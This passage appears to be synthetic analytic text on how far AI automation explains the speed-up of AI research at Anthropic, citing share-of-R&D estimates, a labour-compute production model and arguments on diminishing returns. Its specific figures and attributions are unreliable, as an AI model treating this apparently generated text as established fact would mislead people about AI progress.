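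Lorica says other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and Anthropic's own figures fit this view. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. AI can help a good deal without leading the work, but it seems unlikely to have caused most of a speed-up that began in October 2025.

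Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that even the current figure of 80 percent is too high. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to buy more of it. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. After allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half. If he is right, the money that went into AI after ChatGPT may account for more of the speed-up, because it paid for the extra compute.

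Faster research also uses up easy improvements faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each provides half of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double total progress. She estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need to work about ten times faster to sustain that doubled pace, because each new improvement takes more effort to find.

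Some improvements that AI helps to find may be ideas that were already published. As AI makes published methods easier to try, companies can also work through the backlog that human engineers had no time to examine. Patel and Han mention a similar possibility for training data, where automated researchers could try many ways of selecting text. In July, METR (2026) listed entries in the NanoGPT contest among the known cases of AI contributing to research, but warned that people mostly report the successes.

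METR's 80 percent figure therefore measures how much of the speed-up came from AI's work, but doesn't show how old the ideas were. If much of that work is trying published methods, progress should slow once the good ones are in use, unless AI also gets better at inventing new ones. METR saw no strong sign of diminishing returns at Anthropic by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.
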